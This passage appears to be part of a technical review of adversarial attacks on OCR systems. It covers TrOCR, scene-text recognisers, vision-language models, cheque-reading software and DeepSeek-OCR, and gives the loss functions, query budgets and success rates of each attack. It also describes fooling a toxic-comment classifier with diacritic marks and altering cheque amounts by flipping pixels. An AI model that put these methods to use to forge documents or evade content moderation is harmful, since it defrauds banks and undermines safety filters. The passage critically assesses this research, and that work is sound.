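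In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked five scene-text recognisers. Three of them, CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net, use CTC. The other two, RARE and TRBA, write a word one character at a time, using attention to select the relevant part of the image at each step. Xu and colleagues describe their study as the first attack on scene-text recognition, but Yuan and colleagues had attacked CRNN in a 2018 preprint, so the new part was the tests on RARE and TRBA.

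The attack by Xu and colleagues, like the basic one by Yuan and colleagues, minimises a loss for the target text plus $\lambda$ times the squared L2 distance. The loss is the CTC loss for the first three recognisers and the step-by-step loss above for the other two, RARE and TRBA. Xu and colleagues simplify the step-by-step loss further by treating the terms for unchanged characters as constant and, in effect, minimising the largest of the remaining terms. This directs the attack at whichever changed character is furthest from its target. Treating those terms as constant is an approximation, because an unchanged character that follows a changed one now has a different context. For untargeted attacks, they lower the probability of the true characters until the output changes.

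The program searches for a suitable $\lambda$ for the attack and changes no pixel by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, a tenth of the full range. In the main targeted tests, the target was the true word with two characters substituted. The table shows the results for IIIT5K, the largest of the seven collections of real images, with 2,556 words.

| Recogniser | Output method | Targeted success | L2 distance | Iterations | Untargeted success | L2 distance | Iterations |
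|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 99.9% | 1.25 | 16.1 | 98.3% | 0.89 | 9.3 |
| Rosetta | CTC | 99.6% | 1.12 | 28.7 | 99.9% | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 99.9% | 1.07 | 24.1 | 99.5% | 0.70 | 6.3 |
| RARE | Step by step | 99.8% | 1.27 | 16.8 | 99.96% | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| TRBA | Step by step | 99.4% | 1.21 | 45.1 | 99.96% | 0.56 | 5.1 |

Writing text step by step did little to protect RARE and TRBA. Targeted attacks on them succeeded about as often as attacks on the CTC recognisers, with perturbations of similar size. Attacks on TRBA needed the most iterations, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to its deeper network.

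Targeted and untargeted attacks both nearly always worked, but for TRBA a targeted attack took about nine times as many iterations and had roughly twice the L2 distance. Targets that required more character edits also took more iterations. On another dataset, the average for TRBA rose from 42 iterations for one edit to 72 for two.

Xu and colleagues do not state clearly whether a targeted attack had to produce the target text to count as a success. They say they ran each attack until the edit distance was no longer zero, which makes sense for an untargeted attack but not for one that must match a target. The targeted attacks were much more demanding, which suggests that they did have to produce the target text.

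The decoders in these recognisers learned from 14.4 million synthetic images of cropped words, so they could pick up which letters tend to follow each other but not how sentences work. In the published examples, attacks made TRBA read "veer" as "ieee" and "2003" as "2020". It might be harder to force such outputs from a decoder trained on running text.

Xu and colleagues also sent 800 altered images to Baidu's commercial OCR service. They had made the images using CRNN and TRBA, without access to Baidu's model. The success rate was 25% to 27% for images from targeted attacks and 21% to 22% for images from untargeted ones.

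These rates are hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues do not report how often Baidu misread the same images before the attack. Their own five recognisers misread between 6% and 36% of the unaltered images, depending on the recogniser and the collection. Their examples include "graphic" read as "9raphic" and "books" read as "OOKS", errors that an attacker would not obviously choose.

### A separate loss for each token

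TrOCR has a much larger decoder, which its developers trained on text before they adapted it to OCR. Beerens and Higham attacked its smallest version, which has 62 million parameters. They used the 1,861 test images, from 128 writers, in the IAM database of English handwriting.

Their most successful targeted attack adapts a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for image classifiers. It works with logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Let $F^i_k(x')$ be the logit of token $k$ at position $i$, and let $t'_i$ be the target token there. The attack minimises

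$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \sum_i \max\left(0,\; \max_{k \ne t'_i} F^i_k(x') - F^i_{t'_i}(x')\right).$$

Each term in the sum measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit among the other tokens. If the target "now" has a logit of 6 and the highest other logit is 9, for "not", the term is 3. The term is zero once the target's logit is at least as high as any other, so the attack can concentrate its changes on the tokens that are still wrong. The training loss, by contrast, never quite reaches zero, so part of its gradient goes towards making correct tokens even more probable.

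For an untargeted attack, Beerens and Higham reverse the subtraction. Each term then measures how far the original token's score exceeds the highest score of any other token, and the attack aims to reduce that difference to zero at every position.

Attacks on other step-by-step models have run into similar trouble with the training loss. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfeit Answers* that this loss stopped improving before the document question-answering models they attacked gave the target answers. They switched to a loss that averages almost the same logit gaps, and their attacks succeeded more often.

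### Ruining a transcription

Beerens and Higham compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with two simpler untargeted methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss once and changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that would make another token more likely than the original at each position. In practice, that token was almost always the one originally ranked second.

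They rescaled each perturbation to a series of sizes, from zero to about 1% of the L2 norm of the original image, and measured the average CER at each size. The Carlini-Wagner attack raised the CER most when the perturbation was small. FGSM overtook it only after the CER had passed 1, and DeepFool was the weakest throughout.

The difference follows from what each method optimises. The Carlini-Wagner loss stops falling as soon as any other token scores higher than the original, even if the two share most of their letters. FGSM lowers the probability of the true text without such a stopping point, which tends to remove similar tokens as well.

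One of their examples shows how the errors change as the perturbation grows. The handwritten line reads: "The Thetans," he said, "are presumably here to". With a perturbation of 0.1% of the image's norm, TrOCR read "Thetans" as "Rhetau" and "are" as "one". At 1%, its output was unrelated to the line but still somewhat coherent. At 10%, where the perturbation was visible, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then fell into a repetition loop.

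Beerens and Higham note that inserted text causes much of the increase once the average CER has passed 1. Still, their examples leave little doubt that a faint perturbation can make the transcription of a line useless. They based the claim that people would not notice the change on their own inspection of the images and did not test it with other viewers.

### Steering it to a chosen text

For the targeted test, Beerens and Higham picked a random position in each line and set the target to the token that TrOCR ranked tenth at that position. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced exactly the target text for 25.7% of the images, or about 478 lines. FGSM succeeded on 8.5%, and a method that repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the problem succeeded on 8.4%.

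The Carlini-Wagner attack's lead is more impressive than these figures suggest, because Beerens and Higham tested each of its perturbations only at the original size. They tried the other two methods' perturbations at many sizes and counted an attack on an image as successful if any size worked.

In their best-known example, TrOCR correctly read the original image as "A robot may not injure a human being" and the altered image as "A robot may now injure a human being". A spelling checker would accept both. Beerens wrote the line by hand and scanned it, so it is not one of the 1,861 test images and does not show how often an attacker could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

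Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones on any recogniser, and writing step by step makes them harder still. Changing the chosen token changes the decoder's context for every later token, yet the rest of the line must stay intact. If each token of a 12-token line in an altered image had an independent 95% chance of matching the target, the whole line would match only 54% of the time. The other 46% of outputs would still count as successes for an attacker who only wanted an error.

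Targeted attacks took more effort than untargeted ones. Beerens and Higham had to raise $c$, the weight on changing the text, from 0.05 to 15. They also started from a random perturbation 100 times larger and allowed 50 iterations instead of 30. The size of the gap is hard to quantify because they report average CER for untargeted attacks and exact matches for targeted ones.

An attacker with full access might exceed the 25.7% rate for TrOCR. Beerens and Higham used the same weight $c$ for every image and at most 50 iterations, while Song and Shmatikov used 1,000 iterations against Tesseract. Searching for a suitable weight for each image, as Yuan and colleagues did, might raise the rate considerably.

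The choice of target also matters. Beerens and Higham chose the tenth most likely token as a representative level of difficulty, and they say other targets would be worth testing. That token may be a word that fits the sentence or a meaningless fragment, whereas an attacker would usually want a particular word or number.

It is also unclear whether the perturbations would survive being saved as an ordinary image file. Successful Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about 0.3% of the image's norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.003 per pixel, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rounding to whole levels would erase many of the smaller changes and enlarge some of the others. Beerens and Higham report no test after rounding. Pintore and colleagues round the image after every iteration so that the attack accounts for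 the rounding.

The results also do not show how TrOCR would respond to an attack on printed text, because Beerens and Higham tested only handwriting. They call print the simpler case for OCR because its fonts, sizes and positions are more uniform. A recogniser may be more confident on print, and fooling it may require a larger perturbation. They also chose the smallest TrOCR partly because earlier research suggested that smaller models resist attacks better. If that holds for TrOCR, the larger versions would be easier to attack, but Beerens and Higham did not test them.

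### Vision-language models

The models that now read whole pages are much stronger language models than TrOCR, but experiments on general vision-language models suggest that this gives only limited resistance to odd targets when the attacker has full access. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tried to make four vision-language models output chosen sentences unrelated to the image. One target was the full name of an academic conference, which the model was meant to give when asked to describe the picture.

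The researchers tested each model on 500 combinations of 10 images, 10 target outputs and 5 prompts. The attack succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, with GPT-4o judging whether the output met the criterion. Earlier attempts had failed on one of the models using a standard method that takes repeated gradient steps of fixed size. The researchers then switched to an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a change of variables that keeps each pixel within its limits, much like the one used in the attack on Tesseract. A model can therefore appear resistant because of the optimiser used to attack it.

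Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue the opposite, that resistance comes mainly from the decoder's knowledge of language. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." They report that the teacher-forced loss could fall close to zero while the model still described the photograph correctly when generating text freely.

Their measurements give this explanation little support. They sorted the images by the loss from a first stage that used no text prompt. The loss was low for 47 images, and the model mentioned a coconut for 38 of them, which leaves nine that show the reported gap. They also found that, after the word "A", the token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th for every image, with or without the attack. A token at that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2, and the average over the three target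 tokens can't be below 2.7. Either the near-zero losses were calculated differently, or one of the measurements is wrong. The identical rank for 200 different photographs also suggests that the image did not affect the measured rank.

Smaller changes to an image seem to be enough to spoil the output of these models. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) made several models' predictions of the next piece of text less certain with changes of at most 1% of the brightness range, although larger changes had a much stronger effect.

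None of these experiments measured transcription, and research from 2025 and 2026 seems to include no white-box attacks on document-reading vision-language models that did. *AIRRI* reports character and word error rates for one such model, GOT-OCR, but its attacks did not use the model's parameters. The same is true of the pilot on DeepSeek-OCR by Sun and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues' high success rates may not carry over to documents. In their tests, the chosen sentence could replace the entire description, but an attacker who wants to change one amount in an invoice needs the model to write the new amount and still copy hundreds of other words correctly. Clear print would help the model copy the other words, but it would also make the original amount harder for the perturbation to override.

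## Attacks without access to the model, and attacks on paper

An attacker who can't compute a recogniser's gradients can still often make it misread an image, but has much less control over the text it outputs instead. Researchers have made adversarial images using one recogniser and tested them on another. They have also sent many altered images to a single recogniser and compared the outputs, and in one case they printed an altered word and scanned it. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023.

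### Images made for a different recogniser

An adversarial image transfers if it also fools a recogniser that the attacker did not use to make it. If images transferred reliably, keeping a model private would give little protection, because an attacker could make the images with a free recogniser and send them to the private one.

Song and Shmatikov found that their adversarial images for Tesseract 4.00 alpha did not transfer to other OCR programs. GOCR and the older Tesseract engine process images very differently, classifying one character at a time. OCRopus reads whole lines with a recurrent network, as Tesseract 4.00 alpha does, but it first turns every pixel black or white, which destroyed almost all of the perturbation. Song and Shmatikov do not report how many images they tried on these programs.

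Chen and Xu tested whether the adversarial images of 158 sentences that they had made for their Chinese line recogniser also fooled Tesseract, without adjusting the images. They also compressed the images as JPEG files and ran them through the original recogniser again. The table shows percentages of all images.

| Pixels the attack could change | Target text, original recogniser | Target text after JPEG, original recogniser | Target text, Tesseract | Any changed text, Tesseract |
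|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.4 | 38.6 | 19.6 | 84.2 |
| Inside a watermark | 60.8 | 46.2 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| Inside a watermark, darkening only | 52.5 | 47.5 | 19.6 | 88.6 |
| Inside a grey watermark added beforehand | 55.1 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Along the edges of characters | 87.3 | 56.3 | 19.6 | 83.5 |

In every row, the transferred attacks changed Tesseract's output for at least 83% of the images but produced the target text for fewer than 20%.

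The watermark alone caused few of these errors. Tesseract misread 17.1% of the images when Chen and Xu added a plain grey watermark, and 100% after they optimised the pixels inside it. They could not tell whether the perturbation affected features that both recognisers use or added noise that Tesseract handles badly. They report no test with random noise of the same strength, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

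The success rates for the target text on Tesseract also vary surprisingly little. In four of the five rows, the attacks produced the target text on 30 or 31 of the 158 images, although the same attacks succeeded on between 52.5% and 92.4% of images on the original recogniser. If the targeting had transferred, the stronger attacks should have done better on Tesseract too. Perhaps Tesseract confuses the same thirty or so pairs of similar characters whenever an image is noisy. In that case, even 19% overstates how well an attacker can control a recogniser they have never used.

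Of these transfer experiments, only Xu and colleagues' test on Baidu's OCR service involved a commercial system.

### Conversion to black and white, and JPEG compression

Converting a page to black and white removes faint perturbations because it records only whether each pixel is lighter or darker than a threshold. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the threshold is 128. If an attack darkens white paper from 255 to 235 and lightens a black stroke from 0 to 20, the conversion turns the paper back to white and the stroke back to black. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels can flip only pixels that started between 120 and 135. On a clean printed page, these lie mostly along the blurred edges of letters.

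JPEG compression removes less. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. Faint pixel-level noise is mostly made up of fine patterns, so compression changes or erases much of it.

Chen and Xu compressed their images at a quality setting of 20 out of 100, low enough to leave visible damage. Compression cut the success rate of the attack that could change every pixel by more than half, from 92.4% to 38.6%. It cut the success rate of the attack inside a watermark by about a quarter, and that of the version that could only darken pixels by about a tenth. Hiding the perturbation in a watermark made it less effective on uncompressed images but more likely to survive compression.

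After compression, the recogniser still misread 69% of the images from the attack that could change every pixel, although many of the errors no longer matched the target. Compression alone may have caused some of these errors, but Chen and Xu do not report how the recogniser read unaltered images after the same compression. More of the perturbation would probably survive the milder compression common for scanned documents.

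### Printing and scanning

An attack on paper has to survive printing and scanning. The printer turns grey levels into dots of ink, and the scanner measures the page on a new grid of pixels. The scanned word may differ slightly from the original in size, position, sharpness and brightness, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to survive.

Song and Shmatikov tried to allow for this by optimising an image over several scalings at once. They also continued until the CTC loss was very small, so that the network gave the target a high probability and could still output it after some damage to the image. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, a low resolution. Tesseract read the printed word "Superiority" as "inferiority".

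The perturbation for this word had an L2 distance of 14.3, about five times that of the digital example. Because L2 distance is calculated from squared changes, this equals turning about 51 black pixels white, compared with about two in the digital example. The noise was plainly visible, but the word was still easy to read.

Attacks on printed text rarely succeeded because Tesseract tolerates little noise. Song and Shmatikov tested it on 500 altered images of single words and found that it rejected more of them as the L2 distance from the originals increased. A perturbation therefore has to be strong enough to survive scanning but weak enough for Tesseract to accept the image. Song and Shmatikov write that this largely defeats existing methods for physical attacks. They mention some successes but show only one and do not say how many examples they tried.

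"Superiority" is therefore good evidence that a targeted attack on paper is possible, but it does not show how often such attacks work. Rejection is an obstacle only for an attacker who wants the recogniser to output a particular text. An attacker who wants to keep a document out of a search index would be satisfied if Tesseract returned nothing. A recogniser built to accept noisy photographs might be more vulnerable to targeted attacks on paper, since it would reject fewer images.

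### Flipping pixels in black-and-white images

Despite what Song and Shmatikov's experience with OCRopus could suggest, working in black and white does not protect a recogniser if the attacker turns some pixels completely from black to white or the reverse. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. Thresholding the image leaves such changes in place.

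The methods in the previous two sections move many pixels by small amounts, which is impossible when a pixel has only two values. If an attack lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.9, rounding returns it to 1. If the attack takes steps large enough to cross the threshold, it flips a large number of pixels at once and leaves visible specks all over the image. The attacker instead has to choose a small set of pixels to flip. For an image $x$ with correct text $y$, Balkanski and colleagues write the problem as

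$$\min_{x' \in \{0,1\}^d} F(x')_y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert_0 \le k.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, $F(x')_y$ is the recogniser's confidence in the correct text, and the L0 distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert_0$ counts the pixels that differ. The number of possible sets grows quickly. Even a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 35 quadrillion possible sets of seven pixels.

Balkanski and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which adds pixels to the set one at a time based on how flipping each one affects the confidence score. This does not guarantee the smallest possible set, but it needs far fewer trials than checking every combination. They restrict the changes to the boundaries between black and white, where an extra pixel looks like a slightly rough edge. The search does not need the model's parameters, but it does need the confidence scores, which many services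 may not provide.

They tested recognisers of increasing complexity.

| Recogniser | Images | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100 handwritten digits | Misread 80% of the digits after at most 7 of 784 pixels changed |
| LSTM network trained with CTC | Handwritten numbers from Uruguayan bank cheques | Results similar to those for single digits |
| Tesseract 4.1.1 | 100 printed four-letter words | Read about half as another English word after one pixel changed |
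| Commercial cheque software | 111 cheques | Read 19 as a wrong amount in both digits and words |

The digit result comes from a version of the search that could flip any pixel. The version that could flip only pixels on boundaries needed slightly more flips.

Balkanski and colleagues counted an attack on Tesseract as successful only if the output was a different English dictionary word, so non-words and rejected images were failures. One flipped pixel is a smaller change by L2 distance than the average in Song and Shmatikov's word tests, but those tests required one particular antonym, while any different dictionary word was enough here. Four-letter words also closely resemble many other words, so the attack would probably succeed less often on long words.

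The effect of flipping a pixel depends heavily on which pixel it is. Balkanski and colleagues found that most single flips in an image of the word "idle" made Tesseract more confident of the correct reading. A method that flipped pixels at random and kept the flips that helped the attack performed poorly on longer images because its changes were scattered over several characters. A stray speck on a scan is thus much less dangerous than the one-pixel result may suggest.

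They also proved that black-and-white images are not inherently easy to attack. For any number of classes $m$, there is a simple linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after up to

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

pixel flips. With 784 pixels and ten classes, this is about 166 flips. The proof gives each class a random black-and-white pattern. Two such patterns differ in about half of their pixels, so an attacker who starts from one has to change about half of those differences, a quarter of the image, before another class fits better.

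This guarantee covers only the best-protected image in each class. For a random image and a classifier with two classes, the guarantee falls to an average of $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips, or 3.5 pixels in a 784-pixel image. The classifiers in the proofs are also mathematical constructions that cannot read text. The theorems disprove the claim that a few flips always work, but they give users of real recognisers little assurance.

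### Cheques

Cheque software is harder to attack than Tesseract because the amount on a cheque is written twice, once in digits and once in words. Separate models read the two amounts, and the software flags the cheque if they disagree or if either model's confidence is low. An attack therefore has to make both models produce the same wrong amount with high confidence.

Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply major US banks and tested their attack directly on it. The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the digits and the words.

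They count a misreading as high-confidence if both models give the wrong amount at least 50% confidence. They say that 76.5% of the successful attacks met this standard, although no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. In these cases, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. It took an average of 1,615 queries for the digits and 8,757 for the words.

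The attack made more than 10,000 queries per cheque and received a confidence score for each, which is much more access than a bank would normally give a customer. The experiment also used only image files. Balkanski and colleagues argue that an attacker could avoid printing a cheque, but they did not test a complete deposit. The 17.1% is the failure rate of the recognition software under attack, and a bank may have other safeguards that would stop the payment.

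Even so, the result is more worrying than a similar rate for single words. Systems compare the amount in digits with the amount in words to catch recognition errors. This works well against accidental errors, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same amount, but less well against an attacker who can aim for the same wrong amount in both readings.

### Marks that look like accents

Some attackers control the text but not the pixels. For instance, a person who posts a comment on a website chooses the characters, and the site's software draws them. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) studied how such a person could attack a system that turns the comment into an image and reads it back with OCR.

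Drawing text as an image and reading it back with OCR is a proposed defence against another attack. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, contains many characters that look identical or are invisible. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one can confuse a text classifier without changing what people see. OCR should remove the difference, because both versions produce the same picture.

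Boucher and colleagues got around the defence with combining diacritical marks, Unicode characters that add an accent, dot or hook to the preceding letter. The marks change how the text looks as well as its encoding. An attacker has far fewer ways to place a handful of marks than to adjust thousands of pixels, but the researchers found that these were still enough to cause serious errors.

They chose the marks with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines parts of earlier attempts and keeps the more damaging versions. For TrOCR, the search used only the output text, measuring the number of character edits between it and the input. They set limits of zero to five marks and generated 500 altered texts for each limit.

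On short English sentences, TrOCR's average edit distance rose from 0 without marks to 12 with up to five marks. Dropping five marks and misreading the five letters beneath them would account for only ten edits. TrOCR therefore probably made mistakes elsewhere in the sentence too, as expected from a step-by-step decoder.

The errors also affected programs that received TrOCR's output. With up to five marks, the accuracy of an IBM classifier for toxic comments fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to bring it below 50%. English-to-French translations fell from 60.9 to 24.2 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. In both tests, the search targeted the final result rather than the transcription. For the classifier, the search used the probability assigned to the correct label, which websites don't normally show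 their users.

People read the marked text much more accurately. Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 194 after removing six identical low-quality responses. When participants retyped the sentences, leaving out the marks, between 93.3% and 97.9% got each reported sentence right. Those who made errors mostly replaced a marked word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub".

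Participants also judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. For the six that the OCR-based classifier got wrong, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants answered correctly. The lowest rate for any sentence was 80.4%, for "this band sucks anyways", though participants may have disagreed about whether it was toxic rather than misread it.

The study supports the claim that people can read the altered text. It did not measure whether readers noticed the marks, which are visible and would look odd in most English documents. It also had no control group reading the same sentences without marks, so it can't show how many of the errors the marks caused. For the OCR tests, a comparison with marks in random positions would show how much the search contributed.

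Boucher and colleagues describe their targets as production models, but they ran all of them on their own machines and did not attack any online service. They also suggest, but did not test, that one side in a lawsuit could add marks to printed documents to stop the other side from searching the scans. This is plausible because the marks are as dark as the letters, so they should survive scanning and conversion to black and white better than faint grey noise.

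### When only the text comes back

In a preprint from August 2026, Sun and colleagues tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR using only its transcriptions, although they had the model's weights.

Sun and colleagues describe their work as the first attack on a generative OCR model that relies only on the output string. Boucher and colleagues had already used only the output text to attack TrOCR, which also generates text token by token, but they added marks to the text before rendering it as an image, while Sun and colleagues wanted to find a faint perturbation over a whole page.

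Without gradients or confidence scores, they first needed a number that would show whether an attempt had brought them closer to their goal. They used a measure of string similarity,

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two strings and $M$ is the total length of the blocks of text that match. Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. For "pay 500 now" and "pay 800 now", the matching blocks are "pay " and "00 now", which contain ten characters including spaces. The similarity is therefore 20/22, or about 0.91.

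For an untargeted attack, the loss is the similarity between the new output and the transcription of the original page, so lowering it moves the output away from that transcription. For a targeted attack, the loss is 1 minus the similarity between the new output and the chosen text.

The next problem is to find a change to the image that lowers this loss. Testing each colour value separately would take about six million queries for one step on a page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Sun and colleagues instead add a random pattern of noise to the entire image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the losses of the two results. If adding the pattern gives a lower loss than subtracting it, the estimate favours moving the image in that direction. Averaging over $q$ patterns gives an estimate of the gradient,

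$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x' + h u_i) - L(x' - h u_i)}{2h}\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th random pattern and $h$ sets its strength. After each update, the program brings every pixel back to within the permitted distance of the original.

With four patterns, each round uses eight queries for the estimate and one to check the updated image. Twenty rounds plus one query for the original page make

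$$1 + 20 \times (2 \times 4 + 1) = 181$$

queries at most. This limit does not depend on the size of the image, which makes the method affordable, but the quality of the estimate does. In an image with three million colour values, four random patterns cover very few of the possible directions. Even for a smooth loss, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would typically be around 0.001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

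The loss is also far from smooth. Rounding and JPEG compression may remove weak noise before the model reads the image. If both versions of an image produce the same text, their losses are equal and that noise pattern contributes nothing to the estimate. Stronger noise is more likely to change the text, but the result is then a less reliable guide to the effect of a small update.

The attack did not work in the formal pilot. Sun and colleagues completed untargeted runs on nine English pages, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and none met their threshold for success, a non-empty output with a similarity of 0.05 or less. The targeted runs they completed on Chinese pages did not change the output. On a separate demonstration page, the output changed but never contained the requested phrase.

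The threshold was so strict that DeepSeek-OCR may have misread some of the nine pages, even though none counted as a successful attack. A page with a few wrong amounts would have a similarity close to 1 and count as a failed attack, however serious the errors were for a reader. Even the most dramatic demonstration, in which the model fell into a repetition loop, had a similarity of 0.0571 and would have missed the threshold. The formal pilot excluded the demonstration pages, so they show that severe failures can happen but not how often.

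This loss is also harder to use for targeted attacks. Suppose the attacker wants to change one digit on a page of 2,000 characters. The original transcription already has a similarity of 0.9995 to the target, so the loss starts at only 0.0005. Nearly any other change to the text increases the loss, and the attacker sees no sign of progress until the right digit changes.

Sun and colleagues published their evaluation before finishing it. They had planned to compare the attack with random noise, blur, JPEG compression and another search method, and to submit each original page ten times to see whether the model's output varied without an attack. Because they had not completed these comparisons, they could not separate the effect of the optimisation from ordinary instability in the model. More queries, a larger perturbation or a better search might also succeed where this attack failed. The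 untargeted attack in *AIRRI*, for example, had more success with a perturbation limit about eight times as large, though against different recognisers.

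## What the errors look like and whether they change the meaning

An attack on an OCR system can produce anything from pages of repeated text to a single wrong digit. The repeated text causes a far higher character error rate (CER), but a reader is more likely to believe the wrong digit.

### Errors that follow the shapes of letters

A non-word error produces a string that is not in the dictionary, while a real-word error produces a valid word that is not the one on the page. *OCR Post-Processing Error Correction Algorithm using Google Online Spelling Suggestion* (2012) illustrates both with the sentence "How is your day". A spelling checker will flag "Huw" in the output "Huw is your day" but accept every word in "How is you day". According to *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021), only context can reveal a real-word error.

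Conventional recognisers mostly confuse similar shapes. Mei, Islam and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction*, give the examples of "ri" read as "n" and "m" read as "iii". They compared the OCR text of a 1907 book on British birds with a corrected transcription and found 2,698 wrong words among about 84,500. The errors included "j^ellowish" for "yellowish", "whicli" for "which" and "ni}'" for "my".

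About a quarter of these wrong words were one character edit away from the right word, half were two edits away, and the rest were further away. Roughly 80% of human spelling mistakes are a single edit. OCR errors tend to be larger partly because a recogniser can output two letters in place of one, such as "li" for "h". A reader can usually still guess what the page says despite the resulting non-words.

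Rijhwani, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2020), in *OCR Post Correction for Endangered Language Texts*, found a similar pattern when they ran Google's OCR service on books in three endangered languages. In Ainu and Griko, more than 84% of the errors replaced one character with another. They had expected this, because a recogniser that works from an image is more likely to confuse two shapes than to invent or drop a character. But in Yakkha, 87% of the errors were deletions, partly because the service left out a rare form of a letter.

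OCR systems also split words and join separate words together. *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021) attributes 54% of the errors in a set of historical books to split words and 3% to joined words. *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* cites a much lower estimate, 17% for both together, so the share probably depends heavily on the collection. Splitting a word can produce two valid words, as when "nowhere" becomes "now here".

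Ordinary OCR errors can change the meaning of a text without producing a non-word. Numbers are especially vulnerable because a dictionary check can't detect a wrong number.

### Words, names and numbers that an attacker chooses

In a targeted attack, every changed word can be a valid word, name or number. Song and Shmatikov's antonyms also kept the sentence grammatical, because each was the same part of speech as the word it replaced.

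Replacing a word with its opposite can leave a sentence grammatical but nonsensical. Song and Shmatikov give the example of "They carelessly fired the barn" becoming "They carelessly hired the barn", because "hire" is the opposite of "fire" only in the context of employment. A replacement can also make sense in its own sentence but clash with the rest of the document. For example, changing "I am glad that" to "I am sad that" would look odd in an otherwise cheerful letter, and the attacker may be unable to rewrite all the surrounding text.

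Song and Shmatikov suggest using a language model to reject unlikely replacements, or asking crowd workers whether the altered document makes sense. The attacker needs such checks only if a person will read the output. Awkward wording may not matter if the output goes straight to a program such as a classifier.

An attacker often has more choices when replacing a date or name than when replacing a word with its antonym, but the replacement still has to agree with the rest of the text. In one of the emails that Song and Shmatikov altered, the writer invites Hillary Clinton to a dinner on Tuesday, May 19. They chose "Thursday, May 21" as the replacement because the weekday matches the date, and it also falls within the dates the writer gives for his stay in Washington. "Thursday, May 18" would have been a poor choice because May 18 was a Monday.

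The other errors change the length of a visit from 5 minutes to 50 and the signature from "Terry" to "Jerry". Both are also plausible. Fifty minutes is a long time to "say hello", but nothing in the email rules it out. Someone who saw only the output could not recover the original date, duration or name.

### A reversed meaning with a low error rate

The altered NATO email changes the meaning more dramatically, but a careful reader has a better chance of noticing. The original says that President Obama will increase US forces in Afghanistan and that, as the US increases its commitment, its allies will also make a substantial increase. Tesseract output "decrease" and "decreases" in the two statements about the US and read the one about the allies correctly. (Song and Shmatikov's description of the attack gives the two words the wrong way round, but their figure shows the original and the output.)

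Each altered sentence is grammatical, and the passage now describes an American withdrawal that other countries make up for. But it no longer makes sense for the passage to call the reduction "proof of his resolve" or to say that the allies will "also" make an increase.

The passage has 959 characters, including spaces, and 161 words. Turning "in" into "de" takes two substitutions, and this happens twice, so

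$$\text{CER} = \frac{4}{959} \approx 0.42\%.$$

The table compares this with the altered invitation and with a hypothetical output in which Tesseract twice reads "the" as "tlie" in the NATO passage.

| Output | Character edits | CER | Wrong words | WER | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO passage, "decrease" for "increase" twice | 4 | 0.42% | 2 | 1.2% | Reverses US policy |
| NATO passage, "tlie" for "the" twice | 4 | 0.42% | 2 | 1.2% | None |
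| Invitation, four words or numbers changed | 6 | 0.82% | 4 | 2.7% | New date, duration and name |

The two versions of the NATO passage have identical error rates, although one reverses the policy and the other contains two obvious misprints. All three CERs are below the 1–2% that the review of Australian newspaper digitisation rated as good, so an archive that judged its OCR by CER alone would have no reason to recheck these documents.

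### Fluent errors from generative models

Generative OCR models often produce wrong words that fit the sentence, even without an attacker. In one example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the researchers changed "the Speaker" to "the Squeaker" and "repeated" to "rebound" before showing the sentence to DeepSeek-OCR. The altered words were clearly legible, but the model output "Square" and "rebroadcast". *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) describes the same tendency in models that read text in photographs. They recognise meaningful words accurately but often fail when a meaningless string replaces them.

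*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) compared the letter errors of a vision-language model with those of a conventional pipeline. The vision-language model's errors tended to form real words, while the pipeline's formed non-words. Checking the output against a word list is therefore less useful for vision-language models.
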